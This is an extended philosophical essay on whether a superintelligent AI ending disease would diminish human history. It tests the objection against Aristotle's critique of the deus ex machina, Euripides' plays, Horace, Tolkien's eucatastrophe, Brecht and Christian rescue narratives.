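# The deus ex machina objection to AI solving humanity's problems

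## What is the deus ex machina objection?

The deus ex machina objection is the claim that if a superhuman artificial intelligence ended disease, poverty or war, human history would be worse in one respect, even if everyone were better off. The name comes from the theatre, where a deus ex machina is a rescue from outside the plot. Someone can accept the objection and still believe that AI could do these things safely.

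Physicians and researchers have worked on human disease for centuries, and much of the work is unfinished. In one imagined case, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) cures every disease in a week. The cures are safe and free, and they reach every village. The question is what, if anything, people have lost.

The week is fictional, but an AI company has already made a slower version of the case to investors. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a video for prospective shareholders that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", he thought in less than a decade, according to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026). Two months earlier, he had predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most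 major diseases within next decade*).

The most obvious losses are the researchers'. The philosopher Harvey Lederman discusses two in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. One is discovery. After Amundsen reached the South Pole, nobody else could be first there, and a machine that found every cure would likewise leave none for anyone else to discover. Lederman concludes that being first does not matter in itself. He argues that if we learned an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life was worse for it, because Fleming relieved great suffering and the alien did not. But this is little comfort to researchers if the machine relieves the suffering too. They would then lose what Lederman calls service, work that meets other people's significant needs, which he holds is good in itself for the person who does it.

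Most people never do medical research, though, and would lose neither. But the objection is about more than careers. Generations of people have worked to end disease, and if AI ended it, their work would have contributed little. If that is a loss, it is a loss to the whole history of that effort, not only to the researchers working at the time.

### The argument in steps

Greek theatres used a crane, the mechane, to lift an actor playing a god above the stage. In many tragedies, the god then settled what the human characters could not. Critics have since used the Latin phrase "deus ex machina" (god from the machine) for any rescuer or event from outside the plot that resolves a difficulty nothing within the plot could.

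Carried over from plays to history, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An outside rescue, meaning the solution of a problem by something other than the efforts of those who have it, spoils a story.
2. Human history is enough like a story for this to matter.
3. A superintelligence that solved humanity's problems would be an outside rescuer.
4. Its success would therefore make human history worse in one respect.

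The claim that outside rescues spoil stories comes from drama criticism. Aristotle held that a plot's resolution should come from the plot itself, and the strength of the claim depends on his reasons. If a rescue from outside can belong in a good story, then only some such rescues do damage, and a defender of the objection has to show that a rescue by a superintelligence would be one of them.

The objection depends mostly on the step from stories to history. A clumsy ending takes away a play's aesthetic value, which is what makes a thing good to contemplate. A defender of the objection could claim only that human history would be less satisfying to look back on, but that is a minor complaint compared with the end of disease. A more serious complaint would concern prudential value, which is what is good for the person whose life it is. But on the morning after the cure, a former patient feels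 exactly as well as she would have if a hospital laboratory, rather than an AI, had found it. Her momentary well-being, how well she is faring at that moment, is the same. If she is still worse off, the difference must lie in narrative value, the value that events have because of how they are connected to earlier and later events in a life or history.

Narrativism is the view that how well a life goes depends partly on the narrative relations among its events. The natural test is whether a life is worse when its success is a windfall, owing little or nothing to the person's own efforts, than when the same success is earned. Even a firm yes would cover only individual lives. It would not settle whether standards for plays apply to lives at all, or to a history that billions of people share, and the stronger form of the objection fails if they do not.

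The remaining claim is that a superintelligence would be an outsider. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious, and nothing in it puts such a machine outside the human story. People would have built it, trained it on human research and asked it for the cures. In the same video, Amodei spoke of an age in which "humanity is able to solve problems that have eluded us for millennia", which describes humans as the ones solving them. The objection therefore needs an argument that an AI built by humans would be an outside rescuer. A defender of the objection might reply that even a benevolent superintelligence would take the leading role from humans, whoever built it, but that claim also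 needs an argument.

The answer may also differ from problem to problem. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* points out that problems such as hunger and pollution seem intractable partly because many parties, each used to acting in its own short-term interest, would have to start acting differently. If a machine ended a war by persuading both sides to make peace, they would still deserve much of the credit. A patient has to do much less to be cured. Disease is therefore the clearest case of outside rescue, and if the objection fails there, it is unlikely to succeed for war or poverty.

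### How much the conclusion claims

"Worse in one respect" doesn't specify how much worse, so people who accept the conclusion can mean quite different things by it. Suppose human researchers working alone would reach the same cures in fifty years.

- **A reason to refuse the rescue.** Someone who reads the conclusion this way would switch the machine off and wait the fifty years, while people went on dying of diseases it could have cured.
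- **A cost to weigh against the benefits.** Someone who takes this view would accept the cures, but might put up with a short delay for a version in which people did more of the work. How short is the whole question.
- **A ground for regret only.** Here the loss has no bearing on the choice. A person of this mind takes the cures today, would not wait an hour for a better story, and is still sorry about the way it ended.

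All three attitudes appear in Lederman's essay on a related subject, a future in which machines do all the work people need done. The people he calls hardline pessimists think nothing could make up for the loss of needed work. Lederman says everyone should admit that some value would be lost, but he thinks love, friendship and new works of art would more than compensate. He also defends grieving for things it is good to lose. In Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his in-laws live, young people no longer speak the local dialects, which had words for every stage in the life of a chestnut. He thinks it is reasonable to grieve that loss, but not even the old people there want to go back fifty years, when meals were less certain.

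His example is complicated because the dialects had real value, so their disappearance was a loss of value as well as something to grieve. Grief alone doesn't distinguish the two, but we can tell them apart by asking whether anyone would have given something up to keep the dialects.

The three premises establish at most that there is a loss, not how large it is. A person who wants to refuse the rescue therefore needs a further premise, that a better-made history is worth more than the end of disease, and that is very hard to believe. Lederman goes further and calls it narcissism to bemoan the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. The more modest readings escape the worst of this charge, though not all of it, since even a small loss implies that some delay would be worth accepting to avoid it, and people would be ill during that delay. Someone can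 grant every premise and still ask whether ending suffering matters more than who ends it, because that question is about how much the loss matters.

### Complaints that sound like it

Writers who call AI a deus ex machina usually mean that the rescue will not come. In an article for the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, Anja Kaspersen and Kobi Leins compare the promises made for AI with science-fiction films in which a highly improbable development solves a seemingly intractable problem. They call this "magical thinking", a phrase they trace to a warning by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and they describe many supposed AI solutions as "corporate snake oil and pixie dust". Friedman (2026), in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, likewise describes "AI evangelists" who await a "digital deity". The blog post *machina deus* has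 a slightly different target, the lasting human wish for a god to rule over us, which it finds behind the hopes that AI will cool the planet, make people immortal and bring peace.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* gives the most developed version of the doubt. It responds to people who would speed up AI development now, despite the harm to the climate, in the hope that a superintelligence will later repair the damage. The paper argues that nobody knows how to build a machine of maximal intelligence, that it would need vast amounts of computing power and time, and that its answers might arrive too late. It says that expectations to the contrary "border on wishful thinking". The parts of this case that rely on the weaknesses of AI systems up to about 2024 have aged quickly. The point about getting many self-interested parties to cooperate does not depend on the state of the technology and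 still stands. Doctors have their own version of the doubt. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called Amodei's ten-year timetable impossible.

Working cures would answer all these doubts about feasibility, but not the deus ex machina objection, which assumes that the rescue works. A god lowered onto the stage by a crane is both unlikely and an outsider. The deus ex machina objection is to relying on an outsider, whereas the magical-thinking complaint is that the rescue is unlikely.

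However, one objection in the Carnegie Council article would still apply even if the cures worked. Kaspersen and Leins worry that the people a technology affects most have the least say in it, and they quote the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings: "Some people's altruism puts other people under their power." A company that owned the cure for every disease could have that kind of power over every patient. This objection concerns the terms on which patients get the cures, not who ended disease, so an owner who gave the cures away with no conditions would largely answer it.

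A different worry is that dependence on AI will weaken people. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a future in which a vastly more intelligent AI offers relief from the fatigue of making decisions, and people let it choose their dinners, partners, jobs and votes until they are "happy slaves". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a cultural version, in which machine-made content potent enough to override human judgment turns people into "passive consumers of culture". Both works describe harm to people's later abilities. Another fear is that the AI will be hostile, or will do harm without being hostile. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, Walsh (2026) discusses how a badly thought-out instruction to a powerful system could lead to disaster, as it did for the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. In the case of the week-long cure, people get both what they asked for and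 what they wanted, whereas Midas got only what he asked for.

A small change to that case separates the objection from these two fears. Suppose the superintelligence publishes its cures, with explanations any doctor can follow, and then shuts itself down permanently. Nobody depends on it anymore, and it can't harm anyone. It also hasn't disempowered anyone, at least by the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which requires for permanent disempowerment that people lose their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to recover it. If the end of disease still seems to lack something it would have had if humans had achieved it, the objection is about that loss. A reader who finds nothing missing in this version was probably worried about dependence or danger.

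Writers seldom argue the objection in full under this name, and the four steps above are a reconstruction from literary criticism, the philosophy of well-being and writing about superintelligence. The blog post *Does meaning require authorship?* comes close. It accepts that AI may bring abundance, observes that for many people meaning comes from being a cause and not just from enjoying the results, and asks whether humans can "still be authors of history, or only its audience". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives another version in *Amputation of Destiny*, where he objects to superintelligent machines that "usurp the role of main character" even if the quality of life is the same with or without them. Neither starts from the theory of drama, the source of the first premise.

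## Why did Aristotle object to rescue by a god?

The claim that a rescue from outside spoils a story goes back to a few lines in Aristotle's *Poetics*, a treatise on tragedy and epic from the fourth century BC. The better known of his two examples is the end of *Medea*, a tragedy that Euripides staged in Athens in 431 BC.

### Medea's escape

Medea, a sorceress from the Black Sea, gave up her country for Jason and married him. He has now broken his oath to her in order to marry the king of Corinth's daughter, and the king has ordered Medea into exile. Then Aegeus, the king of Athens, offers her refuge. *Euripidean Tragedy* (2023) explains that this offer allows her to plan her revenge and her escape. She sends the princess a poisoned robe and crown, and goes indoors to kill her own two sons, Jason's only heirs.

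Aegeus has offered Medea refuge but no way to reach it. Jason arrives and tries to force the doors of the house. The classicist Edith Hall writes in *Divine and Human in Euripides' Medea* (2023) that an Athenian audience would have expected the doors to open and a wheeled platform to roll out with Medea standing over her children's bodies. Instead she appears in the air with the dead children beside her, in a chariot that her grandfather Helios, the sun god, has lent her. Jason can't reach her. She tells him how he will die and flies away unpunished.

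The usual view is that the actor playing Medea hung from the mechane, the theatre's crane. Paga (2026), in *Divine Manifestations*, counts Medea's exit as only a likely case of an actor appearing high up, and notes that Oliver Taplin doubts that tragedians used the crane at all before about 425 BC. She thinks the crane most probably stood behind the stage building, and that an actor stayed in the air for the whole scene, since getting in and out of a harness would have been clumsy and possibly dangerous. She also warns that playwrights may have overused the crane in Aristotle's century but not in Euripides'.

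The staging matters little to Aristotle's complaint, because his other example involves no crane. It comes from the *Iliad*, Homer's epic about the Trojan War. Agamemnon, the Greek commander, tests his men by suggesting that they go home, and they run for the ships. They would have sailed if the goddess Athena had not told Odysseus, one of their leaders, to stop them. An epic has no stage, so Aristotle must have been using "the machine" partly as a figure of speech for a way out of a difficulty.

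In chapter 15 he says that the resolution of a story should come out of the story itself and not from the machine. By the resolution he means everything from the start of the change of fortune to the end. Then he makes an exception. A poet may use a god for events outside the play: past events that no human could know about, or future ones that someone has to foretell. His reason is that people believe the gods see everything. (The Roman poet Horace later made a different exception, for difficulties that deserve a god.)

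Aristotle allows gods in a tragedy to tell the characters things, but not to settle the plot. By this standard, Medea's prophecy of Jason's death is acceptable if she is more than human, but her escape by chariot is not acceptable.

### After and because of

The rule about resolutions is one case of a more general rule, that each event in a plot should follow from earlier ones by necessity or probability, meaning that it had to happen or usually would. In chapter 9 Aristotle uses this rule to distinguish poets, who relate the kind of thing that would happen, from historians, who relate what did happen. He considers episodic plots the worst because their scenes follow in no necessary or probable order. He also says that an incident isn't part of the whole if removing or moving it makes no noticeable difference.

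Aristotle states the idea most briefly in chapter 10 of the *Poetics*, where he says it makes a great difference whether something happens after certain events or because of them. His favourite illustration is Sophocles' *Oedipus*. A messenger brings Oedipus good news and tries to free him from a fear about his mother, but in doing so reveals who Oedipus really is, which ruins him. Nobody in the play expects this, but the audience can see afterwards how it came about. Aristotle thinks tragedy works best when events are unexpected and yet follow from what went before.

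He also describes a case that is hard to fit to the rule. In Argos, a statue of a man called Mitys fell on his murderer and killed him as he looked up at it. The statue fell by chance, not because of the murder. But Aristotle says that even chance events astonish people more when they seem to have a purpose, and he concludes that such stories are better.

Perhaps an audience needs to see a connection between events, whether or not there is a real one. The statue's fall looks like punishment for the murder. If this reading is right, Aristotle can't be objecting to outside power itself, because people would most naturally imagine a god's purpose behind the fall. A hint of divine justice improves a story when it connects to something already in it, but a god lowered in by crane without such a connection does not.

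Aristotle does not object to happy endings as such, either. In chapter 14 he ranks the ways of handling a killing within a family, and puts first the plot in which nobody dies. Merope is about to kill her son and recognises him in time. Iphigenia, a priestess in a country that sacrifices strangers, discovers that the next stranger to be sacrificed is her brother Orestes. In chapter 13, however, he says that the best tragedies go from good fortune to bad, and he defends Euripides for ending so many plays unhappily. Scholars have argued since the sixteenth century about how to reconcile the two chapters.

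What matters here is how Orestes survives. He learns who the priestess is because she wants to send a letter, and Aristotle thinks it entirely probable that she would want to. Orestes can then tell her that he is her brother. The good outcome has a reason inside the story. Someone who applied the same standard to the history of medicine could therefore welcome the end of disease, and complain only about the way it came. (Whether rules for plots apply to history at all is a separate matter. In chapter 23, which Stephen Halliwell translates in *The Poetics of Aristotle*, Aristotle tells poets not to make their plots like histories, where things often just happen at the same time.)

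### A missing cause

Aristotle states his rule without saying exactly what is wrong with breaking it. Rescue by a god might be a fault because it leaves a gap in the chain of causes, because nobody can believe in it, or because the hero no longer determines the outcome. All three seem to fit Medea's chariot, but they have very different consequences for AI.

The objection closest to Aristotle's own wording is that there is a gap in the chain of causes. The chariot arrives after Medea's revenge, but apparently not because of anything she or anyone else on stage has done. But the gap is smaller than it looks. Hall points out that Medea reminds herself early on that she is descended from Helios, the Sun, and that when she decides to kill the children she counts Helios, Justice and Zeus among her allies. Jason has broken an oath, Zeus punished oath-breakers, and the Greeks swore oaths by the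 Sun. For someone who believed all this, the chariot might follow naturally from Jason's perjury. Dodson-Robinson argues that the exit is dramatically necessary, and Akinboye and Otchere, in *Revisiting Aristotelian Criticism of Euripides' Deus ex Machina*, say that Aristotle and his followers have been unfair to Euripides in general.

Hall attributes the disagreement to Aristotle's account of tragedy, which relied entirely on human ethics and psychology. If Medea was an ordinary woman, the scene was an anomaly to Aristotle. This seems right, but I don't think the earlier hints fully answer his objection, even on religious terms.

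 They show that Helios might help Medea, and leave open why he does so at that moment and not when the king banished her.

Aristotle makes a similar complaint about a philosopher in *Metaphysics*. Anaxagoras, who lived in the fifth century BC, taught that nous put the universe in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates the word as mind, reason, sense or wit. Aristotle admired the idea, and said that whoever proposed it seemed like a sober man after the random talk of earlier thinkers. But he objected that Anaxagoras used Mind "as a deus ex machina", dragging it in when he could not say why something had to be so, and otherwise explained things by almost anything else.

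Betegh (2012), in *The Next Principle*, compares this with a passage in Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates also complains about Anaxagoras. Betegh distinguishes the two complaints, though scholars usually treat them as the same. He thinks Plato objected mainly that Anaxagoras did not explain why it was best for things to be as they are, whereas Aristotle objected to the lack of system. Mind was a "wild card", used to explain events that had nothing in common except that Anaxagoras could not explain them in any other way. Betegh also cites Aristotle's complaint in the *Physics* that Anaxagoras had Mind set a motionless universe going after an infinite time, with no reason for it to start at one moment rather than another. Medea's chariot likewise has no reason to arrive at one moment rather than another.

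Anaxagoras's cosmology has no hero whose efforts could be wasted, so Aristotle's objection to it can only be about explanation. He may have meant something slightly different when he applied the phrase to plays, since people often stretch a metaphor, but the passage is good evidence that he associated the machine with a failure to explain.

If this is the fault, a rescue by a superintelligence need not have it. A historian could trace the week-long cure back to the machine, the people who designed and paid for it, and the centuries of medical research it was trained on. The cure would happen because of that research, not just after it. A crate of medicines that fell from space would be much closer to a modern equivalent of the chariot.

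A rescue by AI would have a cause even if the machine's reasoning were too difficult for anyone to follow, as a defender of the objection might suggest. The machine might also explain its reasoning. The complaint about Anaxagoras applies more naturally to some predictions about AI. Someone who answers every hard question about the future by saying that superintelligence will solve it, but never says how, is using superintelligence much as Anaxagoras used Mind. That fault in the prediction would not carry over to an actual rescue.

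### Implausibility

Immediately after his remarks about the machine, Aristotle says that the events of a play should not be implausible, and that a poet who can't avoid something implausible should keep it outside the play. His example is again *Oedipus*, whose hero has never found out how the previous king died. In chapter 24 Aristotle says that poets should prefer impossible events that are plausible to possible ones that are not. If a poet objects that the plot would collapse without an absurdity, Aristotle answers that the poet should not have built such a plot. He could give the same answer to a poet who needs a flying chariot to get his heroine out of Corinth.

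Even so, implausibility is probably not the basic fault, because it mostly results from the missing cause. Aristotle's exception for prophecy depends on the audience believing in gods, so a god's presence alone can't be what strains belief. He also approves of a statue falling on a murderer at the right moment, which is about as unlikely as anything in Greek tragedy. The chariot is hard to believe because it arrives when it does with so little to bring it there.

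With AI, this diagnosis fails for a simpler reason. Aristotle observes in chapter 9 that people tend to doubt that something is possible until it has happened, and that what has happened is obviously possible. He uses this to explain why tragedians keep the names of traditional heroes, because audiences find those stories easier to believe. If a machine did cure every disease in a week, nobody could then object that such things do not happen.

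A critic could still say, as Aristotle does, that an event can be possible without being plausible, and that a play about that week would not convince anyone. That may be true, but it would be a problem only for the playwright, since the patients would still be cured. It is reasonable to doubt beforehand that the cures will come, but that doubt is just the complaint about magical thinking.

### The hero's part

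The remaining possibility is that Aristotle objected to the machine because the characters no longer bring about their own ending. This reading would directly support the objection to AI, because humans would not have worked out the cures themselves, however believable the cures were and however complete their causal history.

*Poetics* offers some support for this reading. Aristotle says in chapter 6 that tragedy represents action, and that people are happy or unhappy through what they do. Most of chapter 15 is about character, and the rule about resolutions comes straight after a rule that a person of a given character should speak and act in a necessary or probable way. In S. H. Butcher's translation, the rule about resolutions begins "It is therefore evident", as if it followed from the rule about character.

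The translation Hall gives is more favourable still. In it, resolutions should arise "from the imitation of character", which suggests that they should depend on what the characters are like and so, presumably, on what they choose. But the Greek text in Sententiae Antiquae's *Against the Deus ex Machina* has *mythos*, meaning plot, at this point, and Butcher, Halliwell and Anthony Kenny all translate it that way. A reading that depends on the word "character" is therefore not very secure.

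A greater difficulty is that Medea was a strange choice if Aristotle wanted to show how a god can make a hero's efforts pointless. She deceives Jason, poisons her rival and kills her children, and Hall says she sees herself as the agent of Zeus's justice. By the time the chariot appears, she has done nearly everything she set out to do, and the chariot only saves her from the consequences.

The *Iliad* is not much better for this purpose. Hera, the queen of the gods, decides to stop the Greeks and sends Athena, but Odysseus has to stop them. Doctors in the week of cures would likewise still have to treat their patients. A defender could say that the initiative must also come from humans, and that Odysseus was only following instructions. That distinction is fair, but Aristotle doesn't draw it.

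He also approves of a plot in which the hero seems to do very little. In *Lynceus*, a lost play by Theodectes, Danaus is taking Lynceus away to kill him, but because of earlier events it is Danaus who dies. Aristotle uses this in chapter 11 as an example of a proper reversal. Lynceus is more helpless at that moment than Medea ever is, but his rescue follows from the plot. Aristotle does, however, criticise a scene in which a character acts for himself. In chapter 16 he complains that Orestes, in Euripides' play about Iphigenia, announces who he is because the poet needs him to, although nothing in the plot leads to it.

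A defender of the objection could require only that the resolution come from people in the story, not necessarily from the hero. Lynceus' escape probably meets this weaker requirement, but Medea's does not, because Helios never appears in the play. The weaker requirement would also suit an argument about humanity as a whole, since most patients have always depended on other people's work for a cure.

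In a tragedy, requiring the ending to come from people's actions is almost the same as requiring it to have a cause in the plot, because the plot consists of what people do. Aristotle could ask for both without deciding which he cared about more. A superintelligence would separate the two requirements, because its cures could have causes going back through the whole history of medicine even if no human being had discovered any of them. Aristotle never had to say whether such an ending would come from inside the story.

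## Can a rescue from outside belong to a good story?

Horace, who wrote about three centuries after Aristotle, was less strict about gods. In the *Ars Poetica*, a verse letter on how to write, he tells playwrights not to let a god interfere "unless a difficulty worthy a god's unraveling should happen" (in Christopher Smart's translation). He gives no reason for the rule, which takes up two lines (191–192) next to a demand for exactly five acts and a warning against giving a fourth actor much to say.

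A difficulty could be worthy of a god because so much is at stake, or because nobody else could solve it. Smart's word "worthy" allows either reading. A. S. Kline's translation of Horace's *Ars Poetica* (2005) lets a god intervene only in a problem "that needs that solution", which suggests the second reading, that nobody else could solve it.

Disease easily passes the test of stakes, since it kills tens of millions of people a year, while the gods of Greek tragedy often step in to sort out a single family's troubles. It is harder to say whether curing disease needs a superintelligence. If human researchers alone would find the same cures in fifty years, humanity can manage without one, but the people who would die of disease before then still need it.

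Extinction is a clearer case. Suppose a comet is a month away and no human can deflect it. A rescue would meet Horace's condition on either reading. The only alternative would be that everybody dies, so a defender of the objection who would prefer that humans deflected the comet themselves is comparing the rescue with a history that was never available.

Horace says he disbelieves and hates a play that shows Procne turning into a bird, and that fictions meant to amuse should stay close to reality. But he also wants the chorus to pray to the gods for the wretched to get their luck back, so people in a play he approved of could ask for outside help without losing dignity.

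### Gods who started the trouble

Akinboye and Otchere defend Euripides with readings of three plays. Their main argument is that if gods start the trouble, it is reasonable for gods to end it. They borrow a phrase from the scholar D. H. Abel, who says that a deus ex machina often results from a "deus ex initio", a god from the beginning.

*Hippolytus* suits this argument best. Hippolytus, a prince, worships Artemis, the goddess of hunting and chastity, and despises Aphrodite, the goddess of love. In the opening scene Aphrodite announces that, in revenge, she has made his stepmother, Phaedra, fall in love with him. When he rejects Phaedra, she hangs herself, leaving a letter that accuses him of rape, and his father, Theseus, lays a fatal curse on him. Artemis then appears and tells Theseus the truth. Akinboye and Otchere doubt that Theseus would have believed Phaedra's nurse if she had told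 him instead.

In *Ion*, the god Apollo has had a son with Creusa, an Athenian princess, who abandoned the baby in a cave. The boy, Ion, grows up as a servant in Apollo's temple. Years later Creusa meets him there without knowing who he is, and tries to have him poisoned. She finally recognises the basket she left him in, and proves that she is his mother by listing its contents without looking. Athena arrives to confirm that Apollo is the father. Akinboye and Otchere argue that no mortal could testify to this.

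They find gods at the beginning of *Medea* too, because Jason says that Eros, the god of love, forced Medea to save him. She used magic to help him win the Golden Fleece, so it would be strange if she had none left to save herself. They add that Euripides could have smuggled her out with Aegeus, so he did not need the chariot to resolve the plot. This is hard to reconcile with their later remark that Jason and the Corinthians would never have let her go without divine intervention.

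Of the three plays, *Medea* counts most against the claim that outside rescues spoil stories, because it is the only one in which outside power saves a character. Artemis and Athena don't rescue anyone, since Hippolytus still dies, and Creusa and Ion have already found each other when Athena appears. Both goddesses mainly supply facts about the past, which Aristotle allowed.

The principle about starting and finishing gives little support to AI solving cancer or malaria, since no AI started either. It would apply better to a superintelligence that stopped a plague another AI had helped design, but the role of AI in causing the plague would count against AI.

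Akinboye and Otchere more usefully suggest that Euripides ended his plays with gods to correct people who thought they were self-sufficient. They think many Athenians of his time credited their city's success entirely to themselves. They cite the funeral speech of Pericles, the leading Athenian statesman, who praised the citizens at length and treated religious festivals as relaxation. A story in which humans solve every problem unaided may flatter people by overstating what they can do alone.

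### The sudden happy turn

J. R. R. Tolkien gives the best-known defence of undeserved good endings in *On Fairy Stories*. He coined the word "eucatastrophe", meaning a good catastrophe, for the sudden joyous turn in a fairy-story. He calls this turn "a sudden and miraculous grace: never to be counted on to recur".

Tolkien says that tragedy is the true form of drama and that its opposite is the true form of the fairy-story, so he doesn't dispute Aristotle's view of plays. If he is right, an objector who relies on Aristotle also has to explain why human history should resemble a tragedy rather than a fairy-story.

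Tolkien also thinks the effect of a lucky ending depends on the whole story before the turn, and the Tolkien Estate adds that readers must first believe that disaster is likely. In one of his examples, from a Scottish tale, a woman tells a sleeping man that she has served seven long years for him, climbed the glassy hill and wrung out his bloody shirt, and asks whether he will wake and turn to her. He hears her and turns. She can't make him wake, but she has done a great deal to reach his bedside.

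Tolkien used such turns in his own fiction. The Gibbons Institute's *Eucatastrophe* mentions the cry "The Eagles are coming!" as an example. Some critics have called the eagles a deus ex machina, because in *The Lord of the Rings* they carry two hobbits, Frodo and Sam, out of the enemy's country. But the eagles reach them only after the Ring has gone into the volcano, which was the purpose of the journey, so they save the hobbits' lives without completing the quest for them.

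A superintelligence that cured every disease would instead be like an eagle that flew the Ring to the volcano in the first chapter. That would have made a much worse book, but Frodo, who never fully recovers from the journey, would have been better off.

Tolkien would probably have had some sympathy for Frodo's side. He defends fairy-stories against the charge of escapism by distinguishing a prisoner who escapes from a soldier who deserts. He thinks people may reasonably want to escape hunger, poverty, pain and death, among other things, although he also says that fairy-stories teach how burdensome endless life would be. He observes that in real life it is difficult to blame an escape unless it fails, whereas critics seem to think an escape is worse the better it succeeds. The same reply applies to the objection to AI, because people who raise it object to the cures even while assuming that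 they work.

It is less clear that a rescue by AI would be a eucatastrophe. People who brought every new problem to a superintelligence would be counting on it, and Tolkien says that nobody can count on this kind of grace. A machine that published its cures once and then shut itself down would fit his description better. Even that rescue would not be very sudden if a company had promised it years earlier.

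### The king's messenger

Bertolt Brecht used the device and mocked it in the same scene of *Die Dreigroschenoper* (*The Threepenny Opera*, 1928). Macheath, a London gang leader sentenced to hang, has tried to bribe a jailer, but his men can't get through the crowds with the money, and his wife's money has gone to Manchester. He is standing on the gallows when his father-in-law, Peachum, turns to the audience. Peachum says that nobody in all Christendom gets anything for nothing, but that the company has thought of another ending so that people can see mercy come before justice for once, at least in the opera.

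Brown, the police chief, then rides in as the king's messenger. To mark her coronation, the queen frees Macheath and gives him a hereditary title, a castle and a pension of ten thousand pounds. Mrs Peachum says life would be easy and peaceful if the king's messengers always came. Her husband replies that in reality the poor come to a bad end, and the messengers very rarely come when the downtrodden have fought back.

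Homan (2018) remembers seeing the show in New York in 1956, when he was in high school. He and his friend were delighted when the messenger came down the aisle, until Mrs Peachum reminded them that no such messengers arrive in real life. That thought ended their pleasure, and nothing in his account suggests that they wanted Macheath to hang for the sake of the plot. One man's memory is slight evidence, but Mrs Peachum's line supports the same view, since she wishes there were more such messengers.

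If audiences distrust the device mainly because it is untrue to life, their distrust is no reason to regret a reprieve that really comes. However, the scene doesn't show that an outside rescue can improve a serious story, because it works as a joke that depends on the audience knowing that a messenger on horseback is a contrived way to end a play.

Brecht also had a political complaint. In notes reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare, he says the messenger guarantees undisturbed enjoyment even of conditions that are untenable in themselves. A comfortable audience could watch a society of beggars and thieves and go home happy because the queen had pardoned one thief. The same criticism might apply to the promise of a cure if governments let hospitals decay while they waited for it, but it would not apply to a cure that reached every village, because that would change the conditions themselves.

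### Rescue by God

Christians believe that the largest story of outside rescue is true. On the usual account, human beings had fallen into sin and could not save themselves, so God became a man and saved them. Tolkien calls the birth of Christ the eucatastrophe of human history, the greatest happy turn of all, and says there is no tale that people would rather find was true.

Believers do not usually think that God spoiled history by stepping in. They celebrate it at Christmas and Easter. This is a better test of the objection than any play, because the story covers the whole human race and the rescuer is far more powerful than the people he rescues. (Stories modelled on it do have critics. Yudkowsky complains about C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, in which the lion Aslan is a figure of Christ.)

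Their contentment doesn't settle the question, though. Someone who thinks God saved her from damnation may feel it would be ungrateful to criticise the plot. She also believes that God is perfectly wise, so she has a reason to trust that he chose the best way to save her. Nobody has such a strong reason to trust a machine's choices.

The Christian rescue also left people with plenty to do. Tolkien says that the Christian "has still to work", and to suffer and die, but may now see a purpose in it. People still needed doctors after the birth of Christ, whereas the week-long cure would leave doctors without work. A believer can reply that this is only the middle of the story. The Book of Revelation promises a time when there will be no more death or pain, and Christians who look forward to it seldom express regret that medicine will no longer be needed.

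The philosopher Mirela Oliva's *Causation and the Narrative Meaning of Life* (2021) offers a reason to think these believers are not simply confused. She argues that the narrative meaning of a life depends on how its events cause one another, and that many of the causes lie outside the person's control. She disagrees with John Martin Fischer, who ties this meaning to the person's self-expression, and with Alasdair MacIntyre, who limits the relevant causes to the person's intentions. She points out that the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl began his memoirs with a portrait of his mother. She also cites psychological research which found that life stories centred entirely on the teller's agency might indicate narcissism.

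Oliva's example of divine intervention is the conversion of Augustine, the fourth-century theologian. As she tells it, he passes some children he has no connection with and hears them singing "Take and read". The song prompts him to read the Bible he is carrying, and he comes to faith. Augustine attributed the coincidence to God. Oliva argues that the conversion would not entirely make sense without the song, the book and the order in which things happened, so it isn't enough for Augustine to know that God helped him. He did only a small part of this himself, but all of it belongs to his story.

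This shows that an outside rescue can be a full part of someone's life story, but not that the story is no worse for it, since a car crash can be a full part of a life story too. Oliva does say that causal relations have a value of their own, which doesn't come in degrees. A fire that warms a room has as much of it as a social worker who helps homeless people. By that measure, a cure from a machine would be worth as much as a cure from a hospital laboratory.

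But she treats achievement differently. In a case she takes from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, Joan protests against a ban on overnight parking by standing on her head for three hours a day. A politician who has just bought a car then gets the town to abolish the ban for his own convenience. Joan has what she wanted but hasn't achieved it. If a superintelligence solved a researcher's problem without using the researcher's unfinished work, the researcher would be in much the same position.

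### What the objector can still say

A defender of the objection can accept all these examples and narrow the premise. Outside rescues might spoil a story unless the story has prepared for them, they require something of the people saved, and the rescuer already has some relation to those people. The Christian account easily meets these conditions. Christians read the Hebrew prophets as preparing for Christ, and they believe that God asks for faith and that he made the people he saved. Macheath's reprieve meets the conditions much less well, since he does nothing to bring it about and the queen pardons him only because it is her coronation day.

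Preparation is the easiest of these requirements for an AI to meet, because people have wanted an end to disease and looked for one for centuries. Tolkien says that a good turn "reflects a glory backwards" over the story, and an AI's cures could do this too. For example, a forgotten paper from 1970 might contain what the AI needed to find a cure. If the AI ignored the medical literature and worked everything out from physics, its cures would reflect much less glory on earlier researchers.

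An AI would also be related to the people it rescued, but in the opposite direction. Helios is Medea's grandfather and the Christian God made humanity, whereas humans would have made the AI. The direction may not matter, since a mother whose grown daughter pulls her out of a river has not been rescued by a stranger. But this comparison favors the AI, because family members usually care about one another, and a superintelligence might cure people without caring about them.

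It is much harder to see what the end of disease would require of people, since most patients would only have to take their medicine. The designers could give people more to do, for example by having the machine publish hints and leave the last steps to human researchers. But patients would stay ill while the researchers worked, and the researchers would know that the machine already had the answer. The woman in the Scottish tale climbed the glassy hill because she had to. If the man had put it there to make their reunion more moving, she would have had good reason to reject him.

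## Is a life worse if its success is a windfall?

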